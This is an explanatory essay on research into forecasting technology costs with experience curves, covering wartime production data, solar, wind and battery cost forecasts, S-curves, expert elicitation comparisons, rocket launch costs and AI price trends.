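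Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three collections. Greenwald, who worked at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, found a formerly classified handbook in the US National Archives that gives early and late costs for hundreds of munitions and became a key source. Their *Online Appendix* (2021) lists the products, which include 15 bombers, 12 fighters, 31 aircraft bombs and 61 kinds of artillery and tank ammunition. Most of the labor figures came from an Air Force report, and others came from Ford's company archive and a wartime study of shipbuilding.

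| Wartime data | Coverage | Cost measure | Average fall per month | Share of fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 152 series: 124 for aircraft, 5 for ships, 23 for Ford products | Labor hours per unit | 6.6% | about 67% |
| Munitions | 523 products | Unit cost at two dates | 0.8% | about 40% |
| Contract prices | 10 indices for the War Department and its branches | Price index | 0.8% | about 46% |

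The shares come from the 2020 working paper and are what remains after subtracting a time trend common to all products. The published article, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), keeps the conclusion that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

These shares depend partly on estimates of prewar experience. Constant growth would have been a poor assumption for weapons, so the researchers used historical statistics. American factories had made about 60,000 planes before the war and made 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.2. The researchers therefore assumed that 136 earlier planes preceded the 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters built during the war, although the model was new. Other plausible estimates often lowered the share due to experience, but it stayed above about 30 percent.

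The contract prices are the weakest evidence. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer excluded the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, from the main regression because the prices it paid had risen. When they allowed each remaining branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original result. The labor results were more robust to the same test.

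However, the 67 percent share for labor may be too high. Ilzetzki (2023) argues in *Learning by Necessity* that the government considered productivity when it divided aircraft orders among plants. If efficient plants received more orders, reverse causality remains a problem at the plant level, even though the war determined total orders. Ilzetzki found signs of this in conventional learning-curve regressions, and most of the 152 labor series track aircraft at particular plants. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer acknowledge that good performance could bring a firm more orders, but argue that most plants were too busy for the government to choose freely among them.

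Ilzetzki's results nevertheless support the broader claim that demand can raise productivity. Ilzetzki isolated demand at each plant by using orders for the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants, since military strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters. A 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent. Plants that were already short of capacity gained the most, and they adopted production lines, outsourced work and reduced absenteeism. A subsidy to an industry with idle factories might therefore raise productivity less than the wartime averages suggest.

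The wartime data are the easiest of the three Oxford datasets to obtain. In May 2022 Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) deposited a public replication package with ICPSR, a social science data archive in Michigan.

### Solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers

The original database had little data on the technologies most important for replacing fossil fuels. Only three of its 51 series are for energy: photovoltaics, wind turbines and geothermal electricity. For *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected global cost and production data for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. They also collected about 140 years of prices for coal, oil and gas.

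For solar and wind, the Oxford researchers used the levelized cost of electricity, which spreads the cost of building and running a plant over all the electricity it generates. The solar costs come from the Performance Curve Database up to 2010 and from the research firm BloombergNEF after that. Other figures come from the International Energy Agency, the International Renewable Energy Agency, BP, the investment bank Lazard and academic papers. The solar record goes back to the first commercial use in 1958, and the researchers cite lithium-ion battery trends from 1995 to 2018, but the electrolyzer record is short and volatile.

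Way and colleagues forecast these costs with the version of Wright's law that Lafond and colleagues had developed. They relied on its earlier validation in about 6,000 hindcasts on some 50 technologies, most of them chemicals. They also ran hindcasts on the four new records, again supplying the actual later production. Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95 percent forecast ranges. The electrolyzer forecasts were less accurate.

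Climate policy models had done much worse on solar. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, while the actual rate was 15 percent. Many of these models set a minimum cost for solar, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it.

The ranges in the new forecasts may still be somewhat too narrow. Their width depends on how much of one year's shock carries over to the next. Way and colleagues set this carry-over at 0.19 for every technology, the average that Lafond and colleagues had estimated from individual series. Lafond and colleagues also reported that the forecast errors implied a value of about 0.4. In the fast transition described by Way and colleagues, solar electricity has a 95 percent probability of costing between \$2 and \$40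 per megawatt-hour in 2050. A carry-over of 0.4 would widen that range to roughly \$1.70 to \$47.

### The savings from a fast transition

Way and colleagues wrote three scenarios for 2021 to 2070 to estimate the cost of changing the energy system. Fossil fuels disappear by about 2050 in the fast transition and by about 2070 in the slow one, and continue to dominate in the third. All three scenarios provide the same energy services. The researchers simulated many possible cost paths for each technology and added up each scenario's costs, discounting future spending.

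The fast transition was about \$12 trillion cheaper than staying with fossil fuels at a discount rate of 1.4 percent, and about \$5 trillion cheaper at 5 percent. The probability that it would be cheaper was about 80 percent. These figures leave out the benefits of avoiding climate damage. They include a larger electricity grid, which costs about \$140 billion a year more in 2050, but cheaper energy more than offsets that cost.

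Nordhaus's 2014 objection applies here too, since a fitted exponent may overstate how much production lowers costs. The wartime results strengthen the objection, because Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer attributed only about half of the decline in their data to experience, whereas Way and colleagues attribute the whole historical decline to it. Way and colleagues reply that experience need not lower costs directly, because it accompanies research and other efforts that do. They also repeated the analysis with Moore's law, under which costs fall regardless of how much is built, and reached similar conclusions. This is a good answer on whether a fast transition saves money, but it doesn't establish how much of the fall in costs would result from building faster.

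The choice of scenarios also affects the savings. Way and colleagues fixed the amount of each technology in advance, so fossil fuel use continues in the third scenario even in simulations where solar power becomes far cheaper. Real buyers would switch, which would reduce the advantage of the fast transition. When green technologies turn out expensive, the model understates that advantage because it doesn't allow a switch to cheaper alternatives. Way and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and call the fast scenario subjective but plausible.

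Way and colleagues offer the energy data and code on request, except where legal restrictions apply. Some of the figures came through the University of Oxford's paid subscriptions.

### Later publications and work in progress

Newer Oxford projects address two of the gaps in the energy study. One is that Way and colleagues did not forecast production, and instead used scenarios based on S-curves, meaning fast growth that levels off as a market fills up. *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues, *Joule*, September 2024) assessed the reliability of several recent forecasting models, including some based on S-curves. Bennet Wagenvoort, Joel Dyer, Lafond and Farmer have announced a study of how technologies spread, "Universality and Predictability of Technology Diffusion".

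The other gap is geographic, since Way and colleagues used global average costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer have announced "Empirical Basis for National Renewable Cost Forecasts". Lafond lists this paper and the diffusion study as in progress, with no journal or data links. Lafond's chapter, "Forecasting Technological Progress", was published in the Santa Fe Institute's volume *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV*, but it is a synthesis and research agenda rather than a new dataset.

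## Who else uses the data, and for what

Outside the Oxford group, some people republish the figures, some cite the two main studies as evidence that progress is predictable, and others apply the forecasting methods to costs that the database doesn't include.

### The public chart

Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run global trends, took its copy of the 66 series from Farmer and Lafond. It retrieved the figures, which cover 1929 to 2013, in December 2023 and had not updated them by March 2026, so the solar line still stops at the price from which Farmer and Lafond made their forecast.

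Each cost is in its own unit, chosen for display, so the height of a line means nothing by itself. If the line for beer is above the line for transistors, it doesn't follow that beer costs more. Readers can compare how steeply the lines fall. A change of unit multiplies every cost in a series by the same constant $k$, and since

$$\log (k y_t) = \log k + \log y_t$$

it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Two lines with the same slope are falling by the same percentage each year.

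Even the slopes should be compared with care, because the lines cover different periods. Many of the chemical series stop around 1972 and photovoltaics start in 1980, so the chart can't show whether solar panels improved faster than plastics in the same economic conditions. Our World in Data's open license covers only its own work, so the original providers' terms still apply to anyone who reuses the data in the chart.

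### Borrowed conclusions and borrowed rates

Our World in Data's explanatory article *Learning curves* cites Farmer and Lafond as a central source on how solar panels get cheaper and "how demand drives this change". Their work supports the first point, but the second goes beyond their method, which has no variable for demand. The wartime study is better evidence for the role of demand.

People who forecast AI's effects on economic growth have used numbers from this research as well as its conclusions. In *The industrial explosion*, published by the research organization Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) consider what would happen if automated factories could build robots that then built more factories. They think the amount of physical labor could eventually double in days. To estimate how quickly robots would get cheaper, they used ranges for how many times production must double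 before cost halves, taken from the supporting information of Nagy and colleagues. Under Wright's law this number is $1/w$, the formula used for the last two columns below.

| Industry group | Doublings of production needed to halve cost | Implied exponent $w$ | Cost cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 1 to 0.1 | 50% to 7% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 0.4 | 50% to 24% |
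| Energy | 2 to 10 | 0.5 to 0.1 | 29% to 7% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 0.5 to 0.2 | 29% to 13% |

*The industrial explosion* concludes that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If robots do all the work of making robots, halving the labor needed per robot lets the same workforce build twice as many a year.

For the doubling time to fall from a year to four days, the growth rate has to double about six and a half times. The robot population grows about 90-fold if each of those steps takes one doubling of the population, and about six-billion-fold if each takes five, the slow end of the range. At the slow end, even a thousand robots would have to become several hundred for every person alive, so growth would probably run into shortages of materials or energy long before doubling times reached days. It would also take more than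 thirty doublings in a row, while the transistor record covers about thirty, the photovoltaics record about 18, and the neoprene record less than a third of one.

One reader objected that Wright's law should differ between levels of intelligence. That depends on what greater intelligence changes. Suppose AI systems learn ten times as much as people do from each robot they build. Experience then counts for ten times as much, and the cost becomes

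$$B (10 x_t)^{-w} = 10^{-w} B x_t^{-w}$$

The cost drops by a factor of $10^w$ as the new learning takes over, then keeps falling with the same exponent. But greater intelligence could also change the exponent or lower the level at which costs stop falling. The database can't show whether it would, because it covers only learning by people.

### Whether the curves are S-shaped

Some readers of the two studies think many of the plotted lines level off, as they would if each technology followed an S-curve, in which fast improvement slows near a limit. If so, a constant yearly rate would be a poor predictor of a technology's later improvement.

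It is hard to tell the two shapes apart early on. Let $Q$ be a technology's performance and $L$ its limit. The standard S-curve, the logistic, is

$$Q = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $k$ is the initial growth rate and $t_0$ is the date when performance reaches half its limit. The curve starts close to the exponential $L e^{k(t - t_0)}$ and falls below it by exactly the fraction $Q/L$. A technology at 5 percent of its limit is therefore only 5 percent below the exponential, a gap that an ordinary year's shock to photovoltaic prices would hide.

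Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, defend the view that technologies improve exponentially. They accept that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, but argue, citing Farmer and Lafond's analysis, that the resemblance disappears over longer periods. They also point to cases where progress only seemed to slow. Clayton Christensen found that the flattening in data on individual components was specific to particular firms, and Rebecca Henderson found that an apparent limit in the optical equipment used to print chips did not last.

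This answer is fair for the long records, but many of the 66 series are too short to show whether a change in trend is permanent. A slowdown in some technologies would also explain why Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts tended to be too optimistic. The random walk is a good default, but the data don't rule out limits.

At Oxford, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) collected about 20,000 data points on solar power in 65 countries and onshore wind in 68 for *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, which is probably the finished version of the national cost study they had announced. They split the cost of building a plant into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12 percent a year. For wind, the cost of turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year, but the other costs have not fallen.

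If one part of a technology's cost falls while the rest stays constant, the total eventually flattens. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about \$43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to approach a floor of about \$35 after that, while solar falls to about \$8. Fitting a single exponential to the total cost of wind would miss the floor.

If Wright's law holds, slower growth in production can also slow the fall in costs. At current growth rates, solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Moore's law and Wright's law would then give different forecasts. Under plausible production scenarios, Baumgärtner and Farmer find that Wright's law gives a solar cost of \$12 to \$15 in 2050, compared with \$8 under Moore's law. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

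### Cost curves against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether cost curves forecast better than experts do. They took the experts' forecasts from elicitations, structured surveys that ask for a range of likely future costs, and produced others with four models based on Wright's law or Moore's law. They then compared both sets, which started from various years no earlier than 2009, with actual costs in 2019. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from the European Union's research news service CORDIS, lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, photovoltaic modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cells.

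The models' ranges, which ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile and so should have contained the true cost nine times in ten, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research center.

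For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual costs. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, since the same decade of climate policy affected all six technologies, two of which are wind power and two electrolysis. Five out of six would then be weak evidence that such forecasts are generally too pessimistic. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

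The data published with the study include 25 sets of expert forecasts and 25 sets of observed costs. The study also compared expert and model forecasts for 2030 for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were again generally narrower. The models' cost forecasts were lower than the experts' for the more modular technologies and higher for the less modular ones.

Models need a cost history, which a new technology doesn't have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* recommends a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) in which experts rate how complex a component is and how much it has to be customized for each site. The researchers then apply the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. In tests on onshore wind, photovoltaics and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of the actual costs. The method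 partly answers the question about new technologies that Farmer asked at the end of the 2009 lecture.

### Rockets

In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) applied the method outside energy, to space launches. They collected data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. Over that period, the average cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit fell from about \$87,000 to \$3,900 in 2024 dollars. The cost fell 21 percent with each doubling of the total payload ever launched.

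One study of launch costs, citing Farmer and Lafond for the practice of hindcasting, fitted Wright's law to the data up to 2015 and forecast the next ten years. It also forecast the growth in payload, whereas Lafond and colleagues had used actual production. This makes the test more realistic, though it covers one technology from one starting date. The most accurate version stayed within its margin of error until 2023. The results suggest that the method underestimates how fast launch costs fall.

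The launch data also show that an experience curve can combine cost reductions within rocket families with customers' moves to cheaper rockets. Within a single family, a doubling of payload cut the cost by only about 6 percent. Since 1995, moves to cheaper rockets have lowered the average cost more than improvements within families have.

### What carries over to AI

The database has no AI series, but AI forecasters can use its evidence on how large the errors in trend forecasts tend to be. Someone with a yearly series of AI costs could use the error formula from Farmer and Lafond to put a range around a forecast, assuming AI costs behave like those of the 53 technologies they tested.

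A forecast of AI prices would have a wide range, because good price records for AI are short. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running language models on standard tests, using 19 months of prices from April 2024 to November 2025. If volatility is the same, the simple version of the 2016 formula gives a five-year forecast nearly twice the standard deviation when it is based on 19 months of data instead of 33 years. Nineteen months is also too short a period to estimate yearly volatility well.

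Rates of cost decline don't directly measure capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they were larger and used more computation per answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

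The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is a unit cost, like the price of a watt of solar capacity. Its trend can help a buyer judge when an existing ability will become affordable, but not when a model will first do something no earlier model could, because there are no past prices to extrapolate.

### Performance records and patents at MIT

Christopher Magee, who spoke at the 2008 Santa Fe workshop, and his group at MIT measure performance more directly. They compiled performance records for 30 technologies, defining each by the function it serves and the knowledge it uses. Their improvement rates are based on the best performance achieved so far, so they can't show a technology getting worse, whereas the Santa Fe data show nuclear power becoming more expensive.

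These 30 technologies account for less than 15 percent of US patents. To cover the rest, Singh and colleagues grouped patents by the overlap between the US and international classification systems, which gave 1,757 domains containing 97 percent of all US patents. They then measured how central each domain's patents were in the network of patent citations. Earlier work on the 30 measured technologies had found centrality to be the best patent-based predictor of how fast a technology improves.

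The estimates, which are predicted from patents rather than measured, run from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for managing networked client-server applications. Most of the fastest domains are in software, which the Santa Fe collection lacks. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured software performance over long periods, so the highest estimates are among the hardest to check.

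In June 2019, long records of technology performance were scarce enough that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, asked the public for them. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA releases new RFI for tech performance prediction* lists ten areas the agency was particularly interested in, including AI, cybersecurity and quantum science. IARPA wanted at least ten years of data and an accurate date for when each technology first went on sale or appeared in print. According to Nextgov's *IARPA wants old tech data*, the agency cited a 2006 study that had compiled a century of data on information technology. The Santa Fe database had already been public for years, but it mainly covered energy, materials and computing among the ten areas, and few of its records went back to a technology's first sale.
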